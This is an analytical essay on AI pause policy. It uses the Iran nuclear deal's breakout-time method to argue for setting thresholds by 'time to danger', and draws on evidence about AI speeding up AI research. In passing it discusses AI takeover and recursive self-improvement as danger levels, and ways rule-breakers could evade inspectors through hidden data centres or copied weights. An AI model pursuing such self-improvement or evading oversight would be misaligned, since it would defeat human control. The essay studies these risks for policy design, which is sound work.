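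This is nearly the opposite of Larsen and Dean's plan, which gives customers more. But the model limits how long any new capability can be delayed, so it excludes long pauses. Its results also depend on how much safety researchers benefit from additional computation, which nobody has measured well. The model is stronger evidence for giving safety research more computation than for the claim that slowing capabilities research is pointless.

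### What counts as capabilities research

The cap depends on distinguishing safety research from capabilities research, which is hard. For example, a tool that catches a model cheating on programming tests makes the model safer, but it also makes the model a better programmer, because the developer stops rewarding cheating during reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and a company will always know more about a project's purpose than its regulator does.

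Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition under which cutting capabilities work slows progress, even if companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid the cut. They also want experts to mostly agree on how the definition applies. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these conditions, but it would leave no computation for safety research and no access for customers.

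They settle for a definition that errs on the strict side because they think missing a project that speeds up AI is worse than wrongly counting a harmless one. They mostly ignore work that uses little computation, and they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development if disputes became unmanageable. Larsen and Dean are similarly strict, counting any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer.

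This is a reasonable response to cheating, but it would also hinder safety research. It would be most likely to rule out projects that study frontier models under realistic conditions, and those projects may be among the most useful.

The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend a minimum share of their computation on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. Publication would avoid much of the argument over what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the whole cost while its competitors got the benefit. The share would start at about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if all of it went to capabilities, and would rise later if the arrangement worked. However, companies may keep their best methods out of published research, which would make the safety work less relevant to real systems.

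A deployment lag instead restricts which AI models can help with AI research, without limiting the computation spent on it. Under a nine-month lag, a company's research could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would still need records of computation and would still have to decide what counts as AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively rate caps as equal to lags or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag helps more in the long run.

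A constant percentage limit gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time late in the intelligence explosion, when rushing is most dangerous and more capable models could help with safety work.

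## The Iran nuclear deal: how a time standard was turned into rules

A cap on research slows AI development but doesn't limit how close a company may come to the danger level. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran first decided how long Iran should need to make the material for a bomb, then worked out how many centrifuges and how much uranium it could have without being able to make it sooner. The September 2026 LessWrong post borrows its time standard from this deal.

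### What breakout time measures

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to around 5% for most power reactors and to 90% or more for weapons. Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

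Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. "Enough" usually means what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, calls a significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium, that is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. The basic calculation is

breakout time = work still needed / (number of centrifuges × work each one does per year)

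The work still needed depends on how much enriched uranium the country already has and how far it has enriched it. JINSA (2022), an American think tank critical of the deal, lists four factors that determine how long that work takes: the size of the stockpile, its enrichment level, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges.

According to the Washington Institute, enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of work. American officials estimated that Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, did 0.9 to 1.0 units a year. At that rate, 5,060 IR-1s would need 12 to 13 months.

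Breakout time does not include the time needed to build the weapon. Iran would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it into a core, surround the core with explosives and fit the device to a missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that in 2015 US intelligence thought the steps needed to make a device would also take about a year, but that Iran could do them while it was enriching uranium.

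The one-year estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government had judged that it was more likely to use covert ones. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) points out that a breakout using only secret sites would take much longer. The main risk at a secret site is therefore that nobody would notice the breakout had begun.

The figure is also for a single bomb. In the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Kelsey Davenport argues that a country would be unlikely to risk war for one untested weapon, and that making several takes longer. Davenport also objects more broadly that breakout time measures a country's capability but not its intentions.

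### Inspecting often enough

Long before the deal, between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA developed criteria for how often inspectors should check each kind of nuclear material. The criteria are based on conversion time, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the time needed to turn a material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

The estimates assume a well-prepared cheat. The country already has the conversion plants, has rehearsed with dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. On these assumptions, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time inspectors take to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. An earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary turns this into timeliness goals:

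| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides and other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals only loosely match the time needed to make weapon parts. A country that diverted weapons-grade metal could finish the parts in ten days, about three weeks before the goal calls for detection. The goals also cover only detection, after which governments still have to agree on what happened and respond. JINSA thinks a breakout time below two months could be too short for the United States and its partners to detect a sprint and respond effectively.

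An AI inspectorate could copy the method but not the numbers. It would assume a competent violator, estimate the violator's fastest route, and inspect more often where less work remains.

### One year, written as limits

Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and, according to the Washington Institute, had 7,154 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% and 196 kg enriched to almost 20%. Defense One reports that American negotiators had instructions to raise the breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more.

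Iran, the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union agreed on limits that would do this:

| | Before the talks | Limit under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | More than 10,000 IR-1s | 5,060 IR-1s | 10 years |
| Enriched uranium | 7,154 kg at 3.67% and 196 kg at 19.75% | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | About 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |

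The deal also restricted the testing of better centrifuges. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, monitoring would have outlasted these limits, continuing for 20 years for centrifuge parts and 25 years for uranium ore.

The limits column doesn't include the one-year breakout time. Inspectors could count centrifuges, weigh containers and sample gas without estimating breakout time. Negotiators needed that estimate only to set the limits. A State Department official later called breakout "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals.

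Many combinations of limits would have produced a breakout time of one year. Defense One explains that negotiators could have let Iran keep more uranium if it ran fewer centrifuges. This flexibility helps in a negotiation because each side can give up whatever it values least.

The deal also rolled back Iran's nuclear program. A freeze would have left Iran two or three months from a bomb's worth of uranium. To extend that time to a year, Iran had to give up about 96% of its enriched uranium and stop using about half of the centrifuges it was running.

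Iran also had to give up much potential civilian use. The physicist Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that one large power reactor needs about 146,000 units of separative work a year. The 5,060 IR-1s could do about 5,000, or 3% of that. Iran could accept this because Russia supplies the fuel for its only power reactor. An AI company with only 3% of the chips it needed to serve its customers would have no outside supplier to make up the shortfall.

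### Disputed estimates and expiry dates

The calculation is simple, but the inputs were disputed, and published estimates for roughly the same equipment ranged from six to 18 months. Tehran put the output of an IR-1 at 0.66 units a year, at which rate the same 5,060 machines would need 18 months. A Washington Institute analysis from before the deal estimated that 6,500 centrifuges would need about nine months starting from natural uranium, or seven to eight if Iran kept 500 kg of low-enriched gas. Another of the institute's papers cites a rule of thumb of around six months for 5,000 first-generation machines.

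Analysts also disagreed about how quickly Iran could rearrange its centrifuges to reach higher enrichment, how many would break, and how much uranium Iran would waste. Davenport cites a 2015 *New York Times* report that the American government had its own set of IR-1 centrifuges to test its assumptions, so it could settle some of these questions by experiment. Iran's newer models had no comparable track record, so estimates for them were less certain.

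Iran's compliance never depended on the estimate of breakout time, so this uncertainty matters less than it may seem. Analysts who estimated six months would count the same 5,060 centrifuges as those who estimated 18. But the uncertainty does affect how much protection the deal provided. If the six-month estimate was right, there was half as much time to respond as expected.

The limits were also temporary. The Congressional Research Service says those that kept breakout time at a year would have begun to expire in January 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) studied Iran's confidential plan for expanding enrichment and estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. A year earlier, before seeing the plan, it had estimated six months.

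Supporters replied that a decade was worth having. It was, but only if governments used the decade to arrange something that would follow it.

### From a year to less than a week

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and later reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the American director of national intelligence still put its breakout time at about 12 months. Iran announced on May 8, 2019, exactly a year after the withdrawal, that it would start to back away from the deal, according to AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline*. Inspectors began confirming breaches that July. Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60% that April.

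| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim agreement | 2–3 months |
| January 2019 | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months |
| December 2020 | 3–4 months |
| March 2022 | As little as one week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week |
| Late 2026 | Unknown |

The December 2020 figure comes from Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), and the next two are US government assessments.

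On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the campaign. That September, UN sanctions resumed under a clause in the deal. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and a memorandum to end the war followed in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the memorandum calls for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions.

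The inspectors have lost track of the program. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November 13 in which the IAEA admits that it doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA estimates that Iran still has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that a senior Iranian official repeated in November that Iran would not send its stock abroad.

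Holdren thinks nobody outside government can state Iran's breakout time today, because it depends on how much uranium Iran can dig out and how many centrifuges survived. By Holdren's figures, Iran could produce enough material for three bombs in four and a half months with a quarter of its uranium enriched to 60% and 1% of the centrifuges it once had.

### Did the design fail?

According to the 2026 post, the deal collapsed because of politics that had little to do with the time standard. The dates mostly support that. The limits held while both sides kept to the deal, and the breaches began a year after one side left. Nobody discovered a hidden plant that made the one-year estimate meaningless.

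The early-warning part worked too. Iran notified the IAEA of its breaches in advance, and the agency reported them, so governments could watch breakout time shrink over several years. They had far more than the 12 months of warning the negotiators had wanted, but a time standard can't make governments agree on a response. They used the time for sanctions, for talks that failed, and finally for air strikes.

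Some of the trouble did come from the deal's design. The expiry dates gave opponents a good argument from the start. The limits also covered only the nuclear program, and Trump complained that they left out Iran's missiles and its support for militias. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it limits training but ignores something that one party cares about more.

Breakout time also became a bargaining tool. Davenport argues that Iran calibrated its breaches to press the other parties for sanctions relief. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, July 2026) describes how a country can deliberately stop three to six months short of a bomb and use that position for deterrence or coercion. An AI company or government could probably do the same by building up to a permitted level and threatening to continue.

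The more serious design problem was that the limits could not undo what Iran had learned. State Department officials judged that even if Iran had returned to full compliance, with the same 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg of uranium, its breakout time would have been less than a year. Its engineers now knew how to operate more advanced centrifuges and could use them in a breakout. Negotiators would have needed tighter limits to restore the one-year breakout time.

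### Enrichment isn't linear either

According to the 2026 post, AI is harder to plan for than uranium enrichment because each AI model helps to build the next. Enrichment is linear, so having half the material for a bomb doesn't make the other half any quicker to produce.

Material for a second bomb takes as much enrichment work as material for the first. But the work isn't spread evenly across enrichment levels, which are what people usually mean when they ask how close Iran is to a bomb. Most of the work goes into the first few percentage points, because a plant has to remove a huge amount of uranium-238 at the start.

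From Holdren's figures, we can calculate how long a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year, about what the deal allowed, would need to make 25 kg of 93% uranium from different starting materials. The third row uses Davenport's estimate that enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the effort.

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Work left per kg of product | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
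| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 0% | 202 units | 12 months |
| 5% | 71% | 58 units | 3.5 months |
| 20% | About 90% | About 20 units | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 97% | 5.3 units | 10 days |

These are theoretical minimums, which assume that the country has enough starting material and loses no time rearranging the plant. The last step is even smaller if 90% is enough. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculates that Iran put about 55,330 units of work into its 60% stock and would need only another 564, or 1%, to take all of it to 90%.

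A ban on enriching uranium above 20% would leave a well-supplied plant five weeks from a bomb's worth of material. Someone who knew only the percentages might think the ban cautious, because 20% is less than a quarter of 90%. A regulator would make the same mistake by treating the step from hacking a small network to hacking a hardened one as a comfortable margin.

So the nuclear case is a better precedent than the post suggests. Negotiators already faced a process whose last stretch takes the least time, and they dealt with it by measuring time instead of enrichment percentages.

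Progress in either uranium enrichment or AI leaves less work to do, but a more capable AI model also does some of the remaining work. A country that goes from 5% to 20% enriched uranium has less enrichment left, but its centrifuges do it at the same rate as before.

The other difference is that no one knows how to calculate how far today's models are from dangerous ones. For uranium, anyone can put a starting and a target enrichment into a free online calculator and get the separative work, because it follows from thermodynamics. Analysts argued about other inputs for Iran, such as how many centrifuges would break, but these changed the time estimate by perhaps a factor of three.

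### Chips, models and uranium

The post pairs AI chips with enriched uranium, as the scarce material that each program needs. Chips have more in common with centrifuges, though, because they do the work and aren't used up by it. The existing model is closer to the uranium stockpile, since it contains work that somebody has already done. On this reading, three of JINSA's four factors have a counterpart in AI:

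| Iran | AI |
|---|---|
| Number of centrifuges | Number of chips |
| Efficiency of each centrifuge | Speed of each chip and algorithmic efficiency |
| Size of the uranium stockpile | No real counterpart, since one copy of a model is enough |
| Enrichment level of the stockpile | Capability of the best available model |

The second row is a problem for AI inspectors. The deal held efficiency down by allowing only IR-1 centrifuges for enrichment, and an inspector can tell an IR-1 from a newer model by looking at it. An IR-1 does about one unit of enrichment work a year and Iran's newest centrifuges do six to ten, but switching to them means building and installing thousands of machines. A developer who finds a better training method can start using it the same day on the same chips, with no visible change for an inspector to find.

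The third row shows how much easier software is to copy than uranium. A given kilogram of Iran's uranium can be in only one place at a time, and inspectors could once account for the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. The uranium took years to produce, and a thief would have to move heavy containers of toxic gas. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks the server finds nothing missing.

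A stockpile of AI models is harder to remove than a stockpile of uranium because models can be copied. After the interim agreement of 2013, Iran diluted or converted its uranium enriched to 20%, which immediately lengthened its breakout time. Deleting a model lengthens the time to danger only if nobody has another copy, and it does nothing about models that are already free to download.

The deal also began with a reasonably good inventory. Iran had declared its plants to the IAEA, and inspectors had been visiting them for years. Nobody has counted the world's AI chips to that standard. The Isfahan plant shows that a single site inspectors can't find is enough to leave the breakout time unknown.

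Secret sites are also easier to hide when more of the work is already done. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* notes that a stock of 60% enriched uranium lets a secret enrichment plant be smaller, because so little enrichment is left to do. A secret data centre can likewise be smaller if it starts from a strong stolen model.

The supply chain for AI is easier to control than the one for centrifuges. Centrifuge materials, such as special steel and carbon fibre, generally have at least one supplier each in the West, China and Russia. By contrast, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on a single German company, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. Governments could track every machine or halt production. A country that wanted to build its own would first have to master several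 of the world's most difficult technologies.

This would limit new chips but not those already in data centres. The nuclear equivalent would be closing every centrifuge factory in the world after customers had received millions of centrifuges.

The parties to an AI agreement would also be different. The 2015 deal bound one country without nuclear weapons, and most of the governments that negotiated with it had them and kept them. An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI, and each would have to let the other's inspectors into its best data centres. Iran accepted limits in exchange for relief from sanctions that stronger countries had imposed. No one could offer Washington or Beijing a similar bargain, so each would have to want the other's restraint enough to accept limits on itself.

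## Time to danger: the definition and the argument

Time to danger is how long a skilled, well-resourced team would need to build a model at the danger level, starting from the models and methods available to it. It is the AI counterpart of Iran's breakout time. The authority running a pause would have to estimate it, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

### What goes into the estimate

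The starting level is the best model the team could get, plus the methods its members already know. Under a pause, the authority should normally assume that the team has the most capable permitted model, because the violators may work for the company that owns it or have stolen a copy.

The team's skill and its chips determine how fast it can advance from there. The authority needs to plan for the most capable team that might realistically break the rules, such as a government laboratory with 10,000 undeclared chips and a staff of former frontier researchers. A small company with 100 chips would take much longer, so a threshold that gives inspectors enough time to catch the company may not give them enough for the government laboratory.

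The danger level is harder to define, and the September 2026 post uses two versions of it. The first is AI takeover and mass-casualty attacks. The second, used for choosing a number of years, is full recursive self-improvement or the ability to help with a biological attack. An AI that can improve itself without people can't necessarily take over yet, though it might be able to soon afterwards, so measuring only the time until self-improvement leaves a little extra time. The authority also doesn't have to estimate how fast an AI would improve once no human limited the pace, which is probably the hardest part of the forecast.

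The authority also has to decide how confident it wants to be of responding in time. Suppose experts' best guess is 18 months, but they see a one-in-ten chance that the team would need only six. If the authority takes 18 months to respond, it has about an even chance of being too late. If it will accept only a one-in-ten chance of being too late, it has to plan to respond within six months.

Once the authority has made those choices, the calculation is a sum. Divide the distance from the starting level to the danger level into steps, and divide the size of each step by the speed at which the team would cover it:

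time to danger = Δ₁/v₁ + Δ₂/v₂ + … + Δₙ/vₙ

Each Δ is a step in capability, and each v is the speed of progress during that step. With very small steps, the sum becomes the integral of 1/v over the remaining capability. For example, a team that covers three 10-point steps at 10, 20 and 40 points a year takes 12, 6 and 3 months, or 21 months in all. A team that starts one step further along has two-thirds of the distance left but needs only 9 months, less than half the time.

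Time to danger doesn't depend on the units used to measure capability. If someone redrew the scale so that the last step counted as 20 points instead of 10, the speed there would double to 80 points a year and the step would still take three months. This is useful because, as Lewis objected, the Epoch index can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. An authority that uses time to danger still has to estimate the months, but it doesn't need an agreed scale for intelligence.

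### More than one danger

A team might reach one danger long before another, so the authority has to calculate a time for each and use the shortest. The times also affect one another. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that automated AI research could amplify the other risks it lists, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

Biological misuse is the hard case. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or other mass-casualty weapons. The post puts the best open-weight models six to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the lag was similar last year, models about as capable as Opus 4 have been free to download since around the end of 2025.

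If Opus 4 was at the danger level, the time to biological danger has been zero for about a year, and no limit on future training can lengthen it. It is far from certain that Opus 4 was at that level, and an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. But even if today's open models fall short of the danger level, the gap may be small, and a team might close it by training one of them further on specialised data. That would take far less time than building a new frontier model.

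Taken literally, the shortest-time rule could then rule out every pause threshold, including a rollback to the best model that people can already download. A sensible authority would probably address the risk of biological attack by other means, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and apply the time standard to dangers that a limit on AI development can still postpone. It would have to admit that its threshold offers little protection against such attacks.

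### How much time has to be left

Time to danger matters because other people need time to intervene. The rule is

time to danger > detection + decision + response + margin

where the left side is the cautious estimate rather than the best guess. Suppose inspectors visit every three months and need another month to be sure of what they have found. Governments then take three months to agree on what to do and two months to shut the site down. That comes to nine months, so with a margin of three months, the threshold has to leave a violator at least a year from danger.

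If violators starting from the most capable permitted model would need only eight months to reach danger, the authority could withdraw that model or cut the number of chips a violator could get. It could also inspect every month and have governments agree on their response in advance. Catching violators a month sooner helps as much as adding a month to their work, and it may burden users less.

### The post's argument

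The case for setting a threshold this way has five steps:

1. Violations take time to detect and stop.
2. Better models speed up the making of their successors.
3. So the last stretch before the danger level goes faster than earlier ones.
4. So a permitted level can be harmless in itself and still leave too little time to stop a violator.
5. So the authority should set the threshold by time.

After the experience with Iran, few people would dispute the first step. The post illustrates the later steps with a model that is 80% of the way to danger. The model might not be dangerous itself, but a rogue team could develop it the rest of the way before anyone noticed.

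The effect could be large. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast at the end of the journey as at the beginning, the speed rises smoothly, and the number of chips stays the same. At a fraction F of the way, the speed is the starting speed times 10^F. The last fifth of the journey then takes only 6.5% of the total time, and the fifth before it takes 10.3%.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds the same tenfold rise into an equation for progress:

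speed of progress = θ × e^(ρF) × (x × K)^ε

K is a company's stock of computing power, and x is the share it spends on capabilities research. F runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The factor e^(ρF) represents AI's help to researchers and rises from 1 to 10 as F goes from 0 to 1. Gan sets ε at one half, so a company has to quadruple its research computation to double its speed. Gan chooses the constant θ so that going from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 18 months at full speed.

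In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so the company speeds up for two reasons. It takes about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway and three to cover the rest. If its computing power stayed at the starting level, the company would take about 32 months in total, according to the equation.

| Part of the distance | Share of the time, chips fixed | Months, chips fixed | Months, computing power doubling every six months |
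|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 41.0% | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| Second fifth | 25.9% | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Third fifth | 16.3% | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 10.3% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Last fifth | 6.5% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

On these numbers, a threshold four-fifths of the way to danger would be less cautious than it sounds, leaving two months if the company's number of chips stayed fixed and about three weeks if it kept growing.

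Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the tenfold rise is an assumption. The company in the model also spends half its computing power on research at full speed, which a team in hiding could not come close to matching. With a hundredth of the research computation, a team would move at a tenth of the speed and need about 21 months for the last fifth. The square-root rule is a rough guide so far from the scale of a frontier company, but it shows that a capability level alone doesn't determine how much time is left.

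It also shows how an authority could trade chips against capability. According to a guess in the post, a pause that allows GPT-6 and N chips might leave about as much time as one that allows the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 and 2N chips. In Gan's equation, halving the chips makes every stretch take 41% longer, which would make up for raising the permitted level from 74% of the distance to 80%.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

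AI now does some ordinary research work. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

That doesn't tell us whether better models arrive sooner as a result. The best evidence on this comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and much of it is secret. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR examined data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current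 speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck to another speed-up over the next year.

The estimate is imprecise, with the speed-up ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that public models alone would fit a less worrying explanation, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace didn't change. He thinks the data on Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

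Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. The unpublished version of its report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, and it called an overall speedup above twofold "plausible". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible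 that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. A pause authority would also have difficulty telling whether a threshold had been met. Anthropic's public statement put the speed-up below 2 and METR calculated 1.97. These estimates barely differ, but because the threshold was fixed at 2, they raised the question of whether the company had crossed it.

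Cotra explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capability comes from training computation as well as from better methods, so if only methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure is higher still. Cotra estimates about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

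Kwa, who also works at METR, starts instead from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers ship, and warns that colleagues disagree with the assumptions. A reader's comment on Kwa's post explains why the rise is hard to interpret. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and more code could not replace any of that work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise suggests that AI has also sped up other parts of the job, or that people now write a lot of code they would once have thought not worth writing.

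### A late arrival?

nostalgebraist offers the best alternative explanation. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index also roughly doubled in pace, in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. If AI were driving a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should by now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, and it isn't. Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later.

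Other data fit the first half of this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, and the best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. The three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

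METR's account of late 2025 is close to nostalgebraist's, since METR also thinks causes other than AI played a larger role then. They differ over what has kept the pace up since. Anthropic redacted the part of the report that gives METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli, who assumes Anthropic bought more research computation over the same period, puts AI's share below half.

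Even half of a doubling would be a real effect, and a tool that writes most of a company's code probably affects how fast the company works. The evidence for the post's second step is good, at least for rich companies and tasks with checkable answers, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

### Scarce chips and harder problems

A team's progress will be fastest just before the danger level only if help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Otherwise the team slows down as it approaches that level, however good its AI assistants are.

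Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, so that doubling the effort more than doubled the quality of the software. If AIs do the research, better software increases the research effort, and each doubling in quality comes sooner than the last. Forethought thinks this could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, even on a fixed number of chips. But it also lists fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles that could prevent this, because researchers need computation to test their ideas.

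Chips would be a tighter constraint for a violator. The AIs that help with research need chips to run, and Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the public does. A hidden team with the same weights and 100 chips could run far fewer copies and experiments. METR's doubling was measured inside one of the richest AI companies in the world, so it probably overstates how much a stolen model would help a small team.

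The need for judgment could also slow progress. In its November tests, METR found models weaker on tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If people still have to make those choices near the end, the last stretch can't go much faster than they can make them.

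The post's conclusion requires a weaker claim than its argument makes. Suppose a violator needs two years to get all the way to a dangerous model, the authority permits models four-fifths of the way there, and the authority needs nine months to catch and stop anyone who goes further.

| Research speed between start and danger | Time for the last fifth |
|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | About 7 weeks |
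| Stays the same | 4.8 months |
| Falls to a third | 7.1 months |

The authority is too late in all three cases. In the last one, the problems get so much harder that research slows down despite help from AI, and the permitted level is still too close to the dangerous one. So a harmless level can leave too little time whether or not progress accelerates. Evidence on acceleration still affects where the threshold should go, because if a violator would speed up along the way, the threshold has to be much further from the dangerous level.

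### Time cannot be inspected

The strongest objection to a time standard is that nobody can inspect it. An inspector can count chips, add up FLOP and run tests on a model, but can't measure how long a hypothetical team of rule-breakers would take to do something nobody has done. A company also couldn't obey a law that only required it to "stay a year away from danger", because it couldn't tell whether its next training run was legal.

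The objection is correct, and it means that a time standard can't replace the other thresholds. Any treaty would still have to name a number of chips, a limit on training computation, a list of permitted models or a maximum test score. Road engineers similarly want drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see, but police can't measure that for every car, so engineers work out a safe speed for each bend and put it on a sign. The Iran deal also turned a time standard into limits on centrifuges and uranium.

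Time to danger adds something to limits on chips and FLOP, even though people who propose those limits already think about time to some extent. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because 16 chips running at full speed would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. But this is the time to reach the treaty's compute limit rather than the time to danger. An authority that tracked only this figure would miss improvements in training methods. If those methods became three times as efficient, 16 chips would still take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but they would take only eight months to reach the capability that previously required it.

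To estimate time to danger, the authority also has to consider all its limits together. A cap on chips that is adequate when the best permitted model is weak may be useless when that model is strong. To judge either the chip cap or the limit on models, it also has to know how often inspectors visit.

Some measurements that companies already make would help with the estimate. Kaplan says that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which gives inspectors an early idea of the starting level. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to the amount of computation as a measure for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Lorica would give the share of model development done by AI at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. That share is directly relevant to the speed in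 the formula, which test scores don't measure.

The authority could also run a trial, giving a trusted team the permitted models and as many chips as a violator might have, then timing how long the team takes to get a small part of the way to the danger level. American officials did something similar when they tested their assumptions about Iran on their own set of the centrifuges it used. With AI, though, the team would have to stop well before the danger level, or the trial would produce the dangerous AI that the pause is meant to prevent. The authority would still have to guess how fast progress would be over the last stretch, where the speed is most uncertain.

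Any estimate will therefore be rough. Progress that would take 12 months without help from AI would take about 11 months if AI sped up the work 1.1 times and about four months if it sped it up 2.9 times, the two ends of METR's range. An authority that needs nine months to respond would have about two months to spare in the first case and would be about five months late in the second. Companies that want to keep training would argue for the lower speed-up, and they would hold some of the evidence that could prove them wrong.

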